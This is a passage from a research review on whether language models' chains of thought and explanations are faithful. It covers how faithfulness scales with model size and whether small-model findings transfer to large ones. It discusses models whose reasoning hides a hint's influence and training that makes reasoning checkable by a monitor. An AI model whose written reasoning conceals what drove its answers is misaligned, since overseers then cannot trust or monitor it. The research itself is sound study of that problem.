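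It is better to average the six results for each model, which gives a correlation of 0.95 between the rankings by size and by faithfulness, with an interval of about 0.79 to 0.99. Ten models are enough to show a trend this strong. Kalyvas and colleagues find a gain of about 12 points per doubling in size in a regression that controls for family, dataset and prompt. They call these analyses descriptive because the same datasets, families and prompts recur throughout.

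Ten models from two families, Llama and Qwen, are good evidence of how faithfulness varies with size within those families. But they are a sample of only two for the claim that larger models are more faithful regardless of developer, because the trend may differ between developers. Adding a third family with three or four sizes would test that claim better than adding more sizes of Llama and Qwen.

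## Whether faithfulness changes with model size

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues reported that larger models usually produced less faithful chains of thought. Several later studies found that larger models produced more faithful explanations. Others, including Young's hint test of 12 models, found no clear trend. These studies used different models and tasks, and measured different things that they called faithfulness.

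### The peak at 13 billion parameters

Lanham and colleagues tested a series of Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Each model answered each question twice, once directly and once after writing a chain of thought. The score was the share of questions on which the two answers differed. Lanham and colleagues expected larger models to score lower, because a model that can answer correctly without a chain of thought has less need for one.

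On seven of eight multiple-choice tasks, the 13B model changed its answer more often than the 175B model. It did so more often than models of any other size on six of the eight, all except AQuA (algebra problems) and LogiQA (logic questions). Models smaller than 13B gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, and Lanham and colleagues suspect that they were too weak to use it.

A second experiment varied the difficulty directly by having models add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each. Larger models changed their answers less often on every version of the task, and a model of a given size changed its answers less often on easier sums. The experiment excluded the two smallest models because they did not reliably answer with a whole number.

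Neither the text nor the captions give confidence intervals for the size curves. All six peaks also come from the same 13B model, so something unusual in its training could have produced them.

### A replication with open-weight models

To test whether the pattern holds in other models, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the experiment with three open-weight model families: Llama 2 (7B to 70B), FLAN-T5 with the related FLAN-UL2 (77M to 20B), and Pythia (70M to 2.8B). The paper defines unfaithfulness as the share of questions on which the answer stays the same, which is the reverse of the original score.

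The Pythia models seemed to reproduce the earlier curve at a much smaller scale. On AQuA, the answer stayed the same 99.6% of the time for the 70M model, 6.7% for the 1B model and 25.6% for the 2.8B model. But these models mostly performed close to chance, and the smallest ones tended to pick the same letter whatever the question. The study's version of TruthfulQA always listed the correct option as A, and the 70M model scored 100% without reasoning. After Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, its score fell to 26%.

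A model that always picks A will give the same answer with and without reasoning, which tells us nothing about the reasoning. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by asking each question again, without reasoning and with the options in a new order:

corrected score = share with the same answer after reasoning ÷ share with the same letter after shuffling.

If a model always picks A, both shares are 100% and the corrected score is 1. If it guesses at random among four options, both are about 25% and the score is still 1. The correction therefore removes the apparent difference between small Pythia models that favour one letter and slightly larger ones that guess, and most of the curve flattens.

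In Llama 2, the trend remained after the correction. The table shows the uncorrected rates for its smallest and largest models, with the options shuffled but in the same order for both answers. The intervals use the basic formula for two independent rates.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning, 7B and 70B | Same answer, 7B | Same answer, 70B | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
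| ARC-Easy (science) | 76% and 93% | 75.5% | 91.1% | 15.6 (13.2 to 18.0) |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 58% and 80% | 61.2% | 74.2% | 13.0 (7.3 to 18.7) |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 57% and 78% | 65.1% | 76.8% | 11.7 (8.0 to 15.5) |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 50% and 74% | 55.5% | 66.0% | 10.5 (6.1 to 14.9) |
| LogiQA (logic) | 34% and 42% | 51.3% | 58.5% | 7.2 (1.8 to 12.6) |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 28% and 46% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 6.5 (1.7 to 11.3) |
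| MMLU (exam questions) | 50% and 53% | 59.4% | 56.2% | −3.2 (−7.7 to 1.4) |
| AQuA (algebra) | 30% and 28% | 40.2% | 36.6% | −3.6 (−12.0 to 4.9) |

On six of the eight tasks, the larger model kept its answer significantly more often, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the trend. However, the trend comes from one model family, and the 70B model ran in a compressed 4-bit form, so the models differed in more than size.

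The location of the peak did not replicate. Among the multiple-choice tasks, Llama 2 13B changed its answer more often than both the 7B and 70B models only on HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. It also did so on the addition problems, but with only three sizes tested, the peak there could lie anywhere between 7B and 70B. Bentham and colleagues put the turning point below 7B for Llama 2 on the multiple-choice tasks and at 1B for Pythia.

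The FLAN-T5 results showed no particular trend without FLAN-UL2, but they are hard to use because some of them look like errors. In the original option order, the 77M, 2.85B and 11.3B models have identical results on 2,376 ARC-Easy questions: 28.41% accuracy without reasoning, 25.84% with it, and the same answer either way 62.04% of the time. Three models of such different sizes would almost never match this exactly, so the table probably repeats one model's results.

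Bentham and colleagues also compared the scores with accuracy across models and tasks. Accuracy explained almost none of the variation in the uncorrected score (R² = 0.025) but most of that in the corrected one (R² = 0.740). They doubted that the corrected score measures faithfulness, because it would imply that a model becomes less faithful simply by getting better at a task.

Part of that increase comes from the correction itself. An accurate model picks the right option even after the options are shuffled, so with four options it keeps the same letter only about a quarter of the time. A perfect model would have a corrected score of 100% ÷ 25%, or 4, compared with 1 for a model that guesses. The corrected score therefore has to rise with accuracy, whatever role the reasoning plays. Although the R² of 0.740 is good evidence that the corrected score tracks accuracy, it is weak evidence of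 how accuracy and faithfulness are related.

### Better explanations from larger models

The word-insertion test by Siegel and colleagues gives the opposite result. One of their metrics, the phi-CCT, is the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the model's answer and whether the explanation mentions that word. It is a simpler version of the probability-based correlation from their 2024 study and accounts for 92% of the variation in that earlier measure.

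The correlation depends on how often insertions change the answer as well as on how good the explanations are. Let h be the share of influential words that explanations mention, f the share of other words that they mention, and k the number of influential words divided by the number of others. Then

correlation = √k × (h − f) ÷ √( (hk + f) × ((1 − h)k + 1 − f) ).

Suppose a model's explanations mention 60% of influential inserted words and 20% of the others. If half of all insertions are influential, the correlation between influence and mention is 0.41. If only 1.4% are influential, as for Qwen 2.5 72B on the common-sense task ComVE, the correlation falls to 0.12. A large model whose answers are harder to change could therefore get a lower correlation than a small one with equally good explanations.

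Their second metric, F-AUROC, avoids this problem because it uses only h and f. The researchers ask for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", since a longer explanation usually mentions more words of both kinds. They plot each length as a point, with f on the horizontal axis and h on the vertical. F-AUROC is the area under the outer boundary of these points. It is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 if explanations mention every influential word and no others. With a single length and the rates above, it would be (1 + 0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 2, or 0.70.

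Within each family, larger models had a higher F-AUROC. All the metrics also rose with accuracy on the task, and F-AUROC had the closest relationship to it. The confidence intervals cover the choice of questions but not the choice of models, which is narrow. Of the 34 open-weight models that the study tested in both pretrained and instruction-tuned form, 19 are Qwen models, and three generations of Qwen count as three of the 13 families. (The largest is a 110B Qwen model, although the text gives 72B as the upper limit.)

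When Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to edit a text so that the model's own verdict on it would change, faithfulness rose by 11.9 percentage points per doubling in model size (95% interval 9.2 to 14.7). Averaging each model's six results before estimating the slope gives the same slope but a wider interval, about 7.5 to 16.4, still far from zero.

The average slope hides a change along the way. This table gives the share of edits that changed the model's verdict, averaged over two datasets and three prompts:

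| Size | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B or 1.5B | 12% | 32% |
| 3B | 35% | 45% |
| 7B or 8B | 77% | 79% |
| 14B | | 83% |
| 32B | | 92% |
| 70B or 72B | 89% | 90% |

In both families, the rate rose by about 21 points per doubling in size up to 7B or 8B, and by about 4 points above that. Some slowing is inevitable because a rate cannot exceed 100%, but growth in the odds of success also slowed, from a factor of 2.5–2.9 per doubling in the smaller models to about 1.3 in the larger ones. The 12-point average therefore greatly overstates the gain per doubling that these models showed above 8B.

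### Mixed results from predicting answers

Mayne and colleagues' normalized simulatability gain is the share of a predictor's errors that a model's explanations remove. A negative score means the explanations mislead the predictor. Each score in the table has a 95% margin of error of roughly 2 to 3 points.

| Family | Models, smallest to largest | Normalized simulatability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 11.0%, 15.8%, 24.2%, 29.2%, 33.9%, 35.6% |
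| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 17.5%, 36.5%, 33.7%, 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | nano, mini, GPT-5.2 | 32.8%, 34.3%, 34.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 26.8%, 33.8%, 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash, Pro | 30.8%, 28.4% |

The scores for Qwen 3 rise with each increase in model size, though the last rise, from 14B to 32B, is small enough to be chance. The proprietary models show no clear pattern. Their developers do not publish parameter counts, so the table orders the models in each family by price, on the assumption that more expensive models are larger.

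The study also counted highly misleading explanations, those after which all five predictors guessed wrong:

| Smaller model | Highly misleading (95% interval) | Larger model | Highly misleading (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 15.1% (14.1 to 16.2) | Qwen 3 32B | 7.4% (6.8 to 8.1) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12.9% (12.1 to 13.8) | Gemma 3 27B | 6.2% (5.5 to 6.8) |
| GPT-5 nano | 8.4% (7.7 to 9.2) | GPT-5.2 | 7.7% (7.0 to 8.5) |
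| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8% (8.0 to 9.5) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4% (5.7 to 7.1) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8% (5.2 to 6.5) | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.8% (7.1 to 8.5) |

The rate for Qwen 3 halves between the smallest and largest models, a drop of 7.7 points that is far outside sampling error. Part of this drop may arise because the small model is harder to predict in general. Without any explanation, predictors were right about the 0.6B model 65.7% of the time and the 32B model 71.2%. In the Gemini family, however, the presumably larger model misled predictors more often, and that difference is also too large to be due to chance.

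Averages over seven datasets hide differences between tasks. On moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit, explanations from the two smallest Qwen 3 models and all four Gemma 3 models made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on these dilemmas (interval −44.9% to −17.4%), although it averaged 33.7% over all the datasets.

### Different kinds of faithfulness

These results may be compatible because they describe different properties. Lanham and colleagues measured causal faithfulness, or whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. The later studies by Siegel and colleagues, Kalyvas and colleagues, and Mayne and colleagues measured explanatory faithfulness, or whether the text identifies what drove the answer. A larger model could be worse on the first and better on the second. For example, it might answer the question about Huhulian televisions by multiplying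 24% by 30% without writing anything down. Its answer would then be the same with and without a chain of thought, which lowers its causal faithfulness, but it could still correctly explain that it multiplied the two percentages.

The studies above fit this distinction, but neither kind shows a consistent trend with model size. Among tests of whether models depend on their reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty found that neither total nor active parameter count predicted how often deleting a sentence changed the answer. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more, regardless of post-training, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Among tests of explanations, according to Mayne and colleagues, *Walk the Talk?* found that faithfulness fell as model size increased.

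The causal results may be easier to interpret if needing the reasoning is separated from following it, because larger models could need their reasoning less and follow it more. If a model would have answered D anyway, removing the chain of thought changes nothing, but replacing 24% with 20% in the text might still change its answer. Comparing answers with and without reasoning measures need, while altering the steps also measures whether the model follows them.

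It is unclear from the published data whether this explains the conflict. The two studies that found a decline share no models with the three that found larger models explaining themselves better. The two groups also differ in tasks, prompts and the age of the models, any of which could account for the opposite trends. Running both kinds of test on every model size in one family would check this directly. This would probably take little computation, since the test with and without reasoning needs only two answers per question.

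### Accuracy as a hidden cause

Accuracy usually rises with size, so a trend with size may really be a trend with accuracy. For the test with and without reasoning, simple arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Two correct answers to a multiple-choice question are always the same, so the answer can change only where at least one of them is wrong:

share of changed answers ≤ error rate without reasoning + error rate with reasoning.

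The 175B model that Lanham and colleagues tested got 96% on ARC-Easy both with and without reasoning, so its answer could change on at most about 8% of the questions. On AQuA, it got 28% without reasoning and 43% with it, so its accuracy set no such limit. A model that is highly accurate both with and without reasoning is bound to get a low score on this test, even if its written reasoning perfectly records how it reached its answers.

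The Llama 2 results fit this account closely. The 70B model kept its answer more often than the 7B model on the six tasks where it was much more accurate without reasoning, but not on MMLU and AQuA, where the two were about equally accurate. Across the eight tasks, the gain in accuracy without reasoning and the rise in unchanged answers have a correlation of 0.87, with an interval of about 0.43 to 0.98.

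Allowing for the limit can reverse the trend. On ARC-Easy, the 7B model changed 24.5% of its answers out of a possible 51.7%, or 47% of the maximum. The 70B model changed only 8.9% out of a possible 16.0%, or 56% of the maximum. By this measure, the larger model relied on reasoning more than the smaller one on six of the eight tasks. The rescaled measure is not necessarily better, since reaching the maximum would require the two answers never to be wrong on the same question. But the direction of the result does depend on how researchers allow for accuracy.

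The addition problems support the same explanation. They vary the difficulty while keeping the model fixed, so model size cannot be responsible for the change in score. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) adds evidence from models' internal activity. It trained probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, to predict a model's final answer while the model was still reasoning. It tested DeepSeek-R1 models of several sizes on questions from MMLU-Redux. Early in the reasoning, the probes predicted larger models' answers more accurately, probably because those models already knew more of the answers.

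In the smaller models, the written reasoning also stayed closer to the probe results, particularly in its first half. *Reasoning Theater* interprets this as more faithful reasoning, caused by weaker prior beliefs about the answer. But the trend is uneven, because the probes performed about equally well on the 7B, 14B and 32B models.

Accuracy could also produce the opposite trend in tests of explanations. If an edit turns a negative film review into a clearly positive one, any model that classifies reviews correctly will change its answer. A capable model can therefore pass the test used by Kalyvas and colleagues without any information about its own decision process, while a small model may fail because it edits badly or misclassifies the edited text. Siegel and colleagues raise a similar concern about common-sense questions. If a question has one natural solution, a competent model that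 has learned to write plausible explanations will often give the true explanation by default.

The evidence for this explanation is therefore much stronger for the decline in faithfulness than for the rise. Accuracy explains most of the decline that the test with and without reasoning found in Llama 2, and probably much of the original decline. For the rise in explanatory faithfulness, the effects of accuracy and size have not yet been separated, because both increase together within a model family. Siegel and colleagues have data that could partly separate them, since models of the same size from different families differ considerably in accuracy. A regression on both size and accuracy, with a term for each family, would show whether size still matters at a given level of accuracy.

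Researchers can also compare models of different sizes on questions they answer equally accurately. With addition problems, they could give larger models longer sums until every model gets about half of them right without reasoning. If larger models still changed their answers less often, greater accuracy could not be the reason.

### A trend that levels off

Mayne and colleagues suggest a different reason for their mixed results. Weak models explain themselves poorly, and faithfulness improves with size until a model reaches a modest level of capability, after which size makes little difference. Studies would then find a strong trend among small models but none among leading ones.

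The data support the levelling off within several model families. In Gemma 3, the score rose by 19 points between 1B and 4B, then changed by −1.6 points between 4B and 27B (interval about −5.0 to 1.8). The interval rules out a gain of even 2 points over nearly three doublings in size. Kalyvas and colleagues also found a slowdown above 8B, using a different test and different models, so the levelling off is less likely to be a peculiarity of one test.

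The levelling off begins at different sizes in different model families, by 4B parameters in Gemma 3 and at about 14B in Qwen 3. Leading models can still show real differences in faithfulness that don't follow size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5.4 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval of 1.7 to 9.1.

It is less clear whether faithfulness itself stops improving or the test stops detecting improvements. The best models in three families, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and GPT-5, all score about 35% to 37%, which could mean that the test has a ceiling. Repeated sampling of Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B showed that inconsistent answers are not the main cause. The limit could instead come from the predictors, which include models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, because they may miss some of the information in a good explanation. Repeating the test with stronger predictors would help to show whether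 the limit lies in the models' faithfulness or in the test.

A threshold can explain why some studies of explanations find a trend and others do not, but it cannot explain the results of Lanham and colleagues. On most of their tasks, the score kept falling from 13B to 175B parameters instead of leveling off.

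## Whether small-model results hold for larger models

Much of the research on what happens inside a model when its reasoning is unfaithful, and on training that might make reasoning more faithful, uses models with fewer than about 15 billion parameters. Most people who rely on this research want to know about much larger models. Whether a finding applies to those models depends partly on the kind of finding.

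### Four things that may carry over

| What may carry over | Example from a small model | What a larger model would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | The model mentions 40% of the hints that change its answer | A rate close to 40% |
| Ranking of conditions | It mentions a professor's opinion more often than a hidden answer key | The same order, whatever the rates |
| Direction of an effect | Training makes it mention hints more often | A rise of any size |
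| Internal mechanism | The hint changes the written reasoning, which then changes the answer | The same causal route |

Any of these can hold while another fails. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to disclose when a cue in the prompt had changed their answer. Their method rewards a chain of thought if a second model, the monitor, can use it to predict what the first model would have answered without the cue. The score is

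G-mean = √( share of influenced cases the monitor catches × share of other cases it clears ).

Before training, the 4B and 235B models both scored 35% on cues that the training did not include. After training, the 4B model scored 61% and the 235B model 70%. Someone using the 4B results to predict the 235B results would have got the starting score and the direction of the change right, but underestimated the gain by about a quarter (26 points instead of 35).

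Equal scores do not guarantee equal behaviour. A monitor that catches 12.5% of influenced cases and clears 98% of the others gets a G-mean of 35%, and so does one that catches 15% and clears 82%. The 30B model disclosed real influence more often than the 235B model, but it also more often claimed influence that had not occurred. The 235B model did not clearly outperform the 30B model overall, so the benefit of training did not rise steadily with size.

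Cue type mattered more than model size. In a separate experiment with the 235B model, training raised the score by 38 points (from 34% to 72%) for cues that recommend an option, but by only 4 points (from 53% to 57%) for cues that argue against one.

### The case for small test models

The need for access to a model's internals is a reason to use open-weight models of any size, including very large ones such as DeepSeek-R1, rather than small models in particular. For example, *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) changes a model's weights so that the model forgets one step of its reasoning, which outsiders cannot do with a proprietary model.

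Saving compute and money is a better reason to choose a small model. Tutek and colleagues unlearned each reasoning step separately, and questions averaged between six and nine steps. Running one model on one dataset took 16 to 20 hours, using one GPU for the smaller models and two for those with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Hase and Potts provide a small version of their experiment for gpt-oss-20b that costs about $6.25 and takes two and a half hours. It raised the G-mean from 47% to 82%, but this was a single training run, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between runs. The savings improve the evidence only if researchers use them to repeat the experiment.

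Small models also let researchers control the training. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, compared models trained on explanations with models trained on correct answers alone, which separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of extra practice. They needed some of the models' original instruction-training data to keep the models from forgetting other skills, so they had to use models whose developers had published that data. Each training run on a 13B model took about 13 GPU-hours. Mayne and colleagues used published checkpoints of Olmo 3, saved at successive stages of training, and found signs that explanations become more faithful during post-training.

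Small models often belong to families that include larger ones, so researchers can test whether a result holds in the larger models. However, models in a family may differ in more than size. Qwen3-4B is a dense model, while the 30B and 235B Qwen3 models are mixtures of experts with 3 billion and 22 billion active parameters. The 30B model therefore has fewer active parameters than the 4B model. Researchers also have to extrapolate a family's trend to apply it to a proprietary model larger than any in the family.

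### The case against

A small model may be unable to do what the test requires. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that Llama-3-8B often wrote empty or broken reasoning when the question included a hint, and they had to exclude those responses from one test. Such a failure is weak evidence about a model that can reason normally with a hint in the prompt.

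Small models may also solve a task differently from larger ones. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *AgentFloor*, tested models on using software tools, including on tasks where one tool's output feeds into another. Switching off Qwen3's reasoning mode lowered success on these tasks by 9 points for the 8B model and 12 points for the 14B model, but raised it by 12 points for the 32B model. All three 95% intervals exclude zero. Karmakar and Chatterjee infer from the models' outputs that the 14B model needed the reasoning to work out the sequence of steps, while the 32B model already knew the sequence and used up its output allowance on reasoning. They measured success, not faithfulness, but the results of an intervention test that removes reasoning would probably also differ among these models.

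Two other differences between small and large models can be mistaken for effects of size. Small models often give less stable answers, so a hint test counts some answer changes that the hint did not cause. They may also have been trained differently from the large models that researchers want to understand.

Mayne and colleagues argue that faithfulness tests rely on failures that become rarer as models improve, a problem they call the vanishing signal. Hint tests rely on models falling for misleading hints, and other tests look for errors in reasoning. If a hint changes 25% of a small model's answers but 2.5% of a larger one's, researchers need ten times as many prompts to get the same number of cases from the larger model. Those cases would also be less typical, because they would come mainly from questions on which a strong model is still unsure. Mayne and colleagues quote the 2025 model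 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

As of early 2026, large open-weight models still changed some of their answers in response to hints. Hase and Potts's training cues changed 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers to MMLU questions, but their held-out test cues changed only 16%. Young's hints changed 20% to 45% of answers, depending on the model. The argument that this signal will vanish is therefore still a forecast for these models, and its strength depends on how persuasive the hints are. If it proves right, researchers will find it hardest to check small-model results on the models that matter most.

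### Disagreement among models of similar size

A finding that differs between small models is unlikely to describe large ones in general. Ye and colleagues provide a clear case in their study of faithfulness decay. On questions about invented categories, all three of their models answered at least 99% correctly, but an error in one reasoning step had very different effects on their lead for the right answer:

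| Model | Share of lead lost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 84.3% | 82.0% to 85.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 18.5% to 23.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −52.5% | −58.0% to −46.5% |

(The figures above for DeepSeek and Llama match both of the paper's tables, but its main text swaps them.) Errors made Gemma more confident in the right answer, so even the direction of the effect varies among three models that differ by little more than 2 billion parameters. Sampling error cannot explain this. A 70B model could resemble any of the three, and Ye and colleagues say they have not tested whether their results extend to larger models.

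They also trained simple classifiers to read the current depth of nesting from each model's internal activity during a bracket-matching task. The classifiers were right 82% of the time for Gemma and 81% for DeepSeek, but Gemma answered none of the bracket questions correctly, while DeepSeek answered 47% correctly. Two models can therefore hold similar information internally and differ greatly in whether they use it, so finding the same information in a larger model would not show that it uses the same mechanism.

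### Unlearning a reasoning step

Tutek and colleagues tested four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 230 questions from each of four datasets. After a model wrote its reasoning, they adjusted its weights to make one step less probable, then asked the question again and had it answer directly. If doing this to any step changed the answer, they counted the reasoning as faithful, because the model had apparently relied on that step's content. As a control, they checked 20 other questions from the same dataset and chose settings that left at least about 95% of those answers unchanged.

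The two Llama models gave very different rates. The intervals below use the basic formula and question counts of 168 to 194, inferred from the published percentages.

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Difference, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 64.4% | 39.6% | 24.8 (14.9 to 34.7) |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 68.6% | 44.3% | 24.3 (14.4 to 34.1) |
| Sports (plausibility of statements) | 64.9% | 29.3% | 35.6 (25.7 to 45.5) |
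| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 71.0% | 30.6% | 40.4 (30.9 to 49.8) |

The smaller model's answers may simply be easier to change. Without reasoning, it was right on 50% of the Sports questions, no better than guessing, while the 8B model was right on 82%. When a model assigns nearly equal probability to two answers, a slight change to its weights can change its answer.

Some answers would also change by chance in both models. Unlearning a step changed 2% to 4% of the control answers on average. If each of the eight steps in a question had an independent 3% chance of changing the answer, at least one step would change it for 22% of questions (1 − 0.97⁸). The true figure is likely to be lower because the changes are probably not independent, as answers to the same borderline questions would tend to change repeatedly. It is still too large to ignore compared with rates of 30% to 40%.

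The faithfulness rate also depends on how strongly the researchers make a model unlearn. In trials with 30 OpenbookQA questions, a tenfold increase in the learning rate raised the 3B model's faithfulness rate from 23% to 97%, but it also lowered the share of control answers that stayed the same from 99% to 71%. Tutek and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each model and dataset, so each percentage describes a model at a particular learning rate.

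The qualitative finding that models often rely on information in their written steps, even when they answer directly, might carry over to larger models. Nobody has yet shown this for a large model with the unlearning test. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test on questions with hints, using three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, but they report no unlearning results for the larger models in their study.

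### Hints that act through the reasoning

The same study does repeat several other tests on larger models. Zaman and Srivastava asked whether a chain of thought can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. They separated two effects on the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = probability with the hint and the original reasoning − probability with neither changed

indirect effect = probability with the reasoning written under the hint, but no hint in the prompt − probability with neither changed.

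In the television example, a researcher would take the reasoning the model wrote after reading the professor's opinion and attach it to a version of the question that omits the opinion. If the probability of B rises, the reasoning carries some of the professor's influence, whether or not it names the professor.

With the professor's hint, the indirect effect differed from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. To save computation, Zaman and Srivastava tested the larger models, a compressed Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, on two datasets. Llama-3.3-70B again showed an indirect effect on both, and Qwen3-32B showed one on StrategyQA. But when the hint was an answer key hidden in the prompt's metadata, the indirect effect for Qwen3-32B was negative on both datasets, meaning that its reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

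A difference in training is a more likely explanation for this reversal than size. Llama-3.3-70B is larger than Qwen3-32B but behaved more like the small models. Like them, it had ordinary instruction training, while Qwen3-32B is a reasoning model. However, the study included only one reasoning model, so it cannot separate the effect of training from that of model family.

Zaman and Srivastava found a similar pattern in a further experiment, in which they sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several responses would mention the hint. For the professor's hint, this chance rose with the number of responses in both small and large models. For the other hints, it barely rose in the small models or in Llama-3.3-70B, but rose in Qwen3-32B.

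The rates carried over less well. In every setting, at least 80% of the small models' influenced responses failed to mention the hint, but the figure for the larger models was as low as 65% on OpenbookQA. This shift is uncertain, because the judge that labelled the responses found only 31% of the mentions that human readers found, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their small-model tests on responses that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

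### Training for faithful explanations

Doi and colleagues trained Tulu-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to give three kinds of explanation: naming the word that mattered most to the model's verdict, rewriting the text with that word blanked out, and changing one word to flip the verdict. An explanation counted as faithful if the edit it implied changed the model's verdict. To build training examples, they blanked out each word of a text in turn and found the one whose removal most lowered the probability of the verdict. They trained on 50,000 such examples for each combination of explanation and task, then tested on about 5,000 new texts.

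| Explanation | Task | Change in rate at 7B, in points | Change in rate at 13B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the key word | Sentiment of posts | +18.0 | +11.5 |
| Name the key word | Implication between sentences | +25.8 | +12.2 |
| Name the key word | Topic of headlines | −4.9 | +9.6 |
| Blank out the word | Sentiment of posts | +16.9 | +9.4 |
| Blank out the word | Implication between sentences | +11.1 | −1.1 |
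| Blank out the word | Topic of headlines | +8.6 | +11.6 |
| Flip the verdict | Sentiment of posts | +6.8 | +29.2 |
| Flip the verdict | Implication between sentences | +9.4 | −5.1 |
| Flip the verdict | Topic of headlines | +16.2 | +36.8 |

The average gain is almost the same for both models, 12.0 points at 7B and 12.7 at 13B. But a setting's gain at 7B is a poor predictor of its gain at 13B. The correlation across the nine settings is 0.11, with an interval of about −0.60 to 0.72, and the sign of the gain differs between the models in three of them.

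The reversal for headline topics is the most convincing of the three, because every condition included more than 4,200 texts and each change has a margin of error under 2 points. The 1.1-point fall is within sampling error. The 5.1-point fall is larger than sampling error, but Doi and colleagues excluded explanations that broke the instructions, which left 536 texts before training and 4,874 after it, so the two rates describe different sets of texts. They ran each experiment once, so chance in training could still have affected the results, and they tested no model larger than 13B parameters.

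### A few hundred cases from the larger model

Suppose a researcher wants to know a large model's faithfulness rate and can afford either 5,000 counted cases from a small model or 200 from the large one. At rates near 50%, the standard error is 0.7 points with 5,000 cases and 3.5 points with 200. If the true rates of the two models differ by 10 points, however, the small model's rate misses the target by about 10 points however many cases the researcher collects. The transfer gap, meaning the difference between the two true rates, combines with the standard error as

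typical error = √( gap² + SE² ).

The last column of the table shows how many cases from the large model would give an estimate as accurate as one from 5,000 cases of the small model.

| Transfer gap, in points | Typical error with 5,000 small-model cases, in points | Equally accurate number of large-model cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 1.2 | about 1,670 |
| 2 | 2.1 | about 560 |
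| 5 | 5.0 | about 100 |
| 10 | 10.0 | about 25 |

Nobody knows the gap between a small model's rate and a large model's without testing the large model. Existing data suggest that it is often more than 10 points. The rates of the 12 models in Young's study have a standard deviation of 14.1 points, so two models picked at random typically differ by about 20 points (14.1 × √2). With a gap that size, about six cases from the large model are as informative about its rate as even an unlimited number from the small one. Choosing models from one family does not remove the problem, since the two Llama models differ by 24 to 40 points.

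The small-model data still help slightly once the large model has been sampled. If the two models typically differ by about 10 points, the best combination of their estimates gives the small model a weight of about 11% and lowers the error from 3.5 points to 3.3. The 5,000 small-model cases then reduce the error about as much as 25 more large-model cases would.

At an influence rate of 25%, getting 200 counted cases takes about 800 hinted prompts. Running that many is affordable for most models available through an online service. It may be too expensive for an experiment that edits weights or repeats training, in which case a small model may be the only option.

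### Why an effect may transfer better than a rate

An effect within one model is a difference between two conditions, such as two kinds of hint. Anything that raises or lowers both rates equally cancels out. A talkative model may mention every kind of hint more often, for example, or a lenient classifier may give it more credit throughout. To see when this helps, write a model's rate in one condition as

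rate = overall average + model's level + condition's effect + interaction,

where the interaction is the model's particular response to that condition. The transfer gap for a rate includes the difference in level between the two models. The gap for an effect includes only interactions, but it includes four of them, because it compares two conditions in two models. If σ² denotes variance across models and the terms are independent, the two gaps have variances of

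rate: 2σ²(level) + 2σ²(interaction)

effect: 4σ²(interaction).

An effect therefore transfers with less error only if models differ more in their general level than in how they respond to particular conditions.

The comparison between self-explanations and borrowed ones meets this condition. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In all five families, the model's own explanation helped a predictor more than the borrowed one did. The advantage ranged from 1.7 points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5, and every interval excluded zero. The faithfulness scores ranged more widely, from 30.2% to 35.9%. The result covers only the top three models in each family, so it is better evidence that findings transfer between developers than that they transfer from small models to large ones.

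The training experiment by Doi and colleagues does not meet the condition. Before training, the rates of the 7B and 13B models differed by an average of 7 points across the nine settings, but their gains from training differed by an average of 13 points. A researcher using the 7B model would therefore have predicted the 13B model's initial rates more accurately than its gains. Hase and Potts found the same pattern with the 4B and 235B models, which had matching starting scores but different gains. Training effects may transfer particularly unreliably because models can differ in how much they learn from the same examples.

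The direction of an effect is easier to check than its size. If a change in the prompt raises a small model's rate from 50% to 70%, checking for an equally large effect in the larger model takes only about 91 counted cases per condition. Researchers who find a large effect in a small model can often run that check even when they cannot repeat the whole experiment.

### Testing whether two models match

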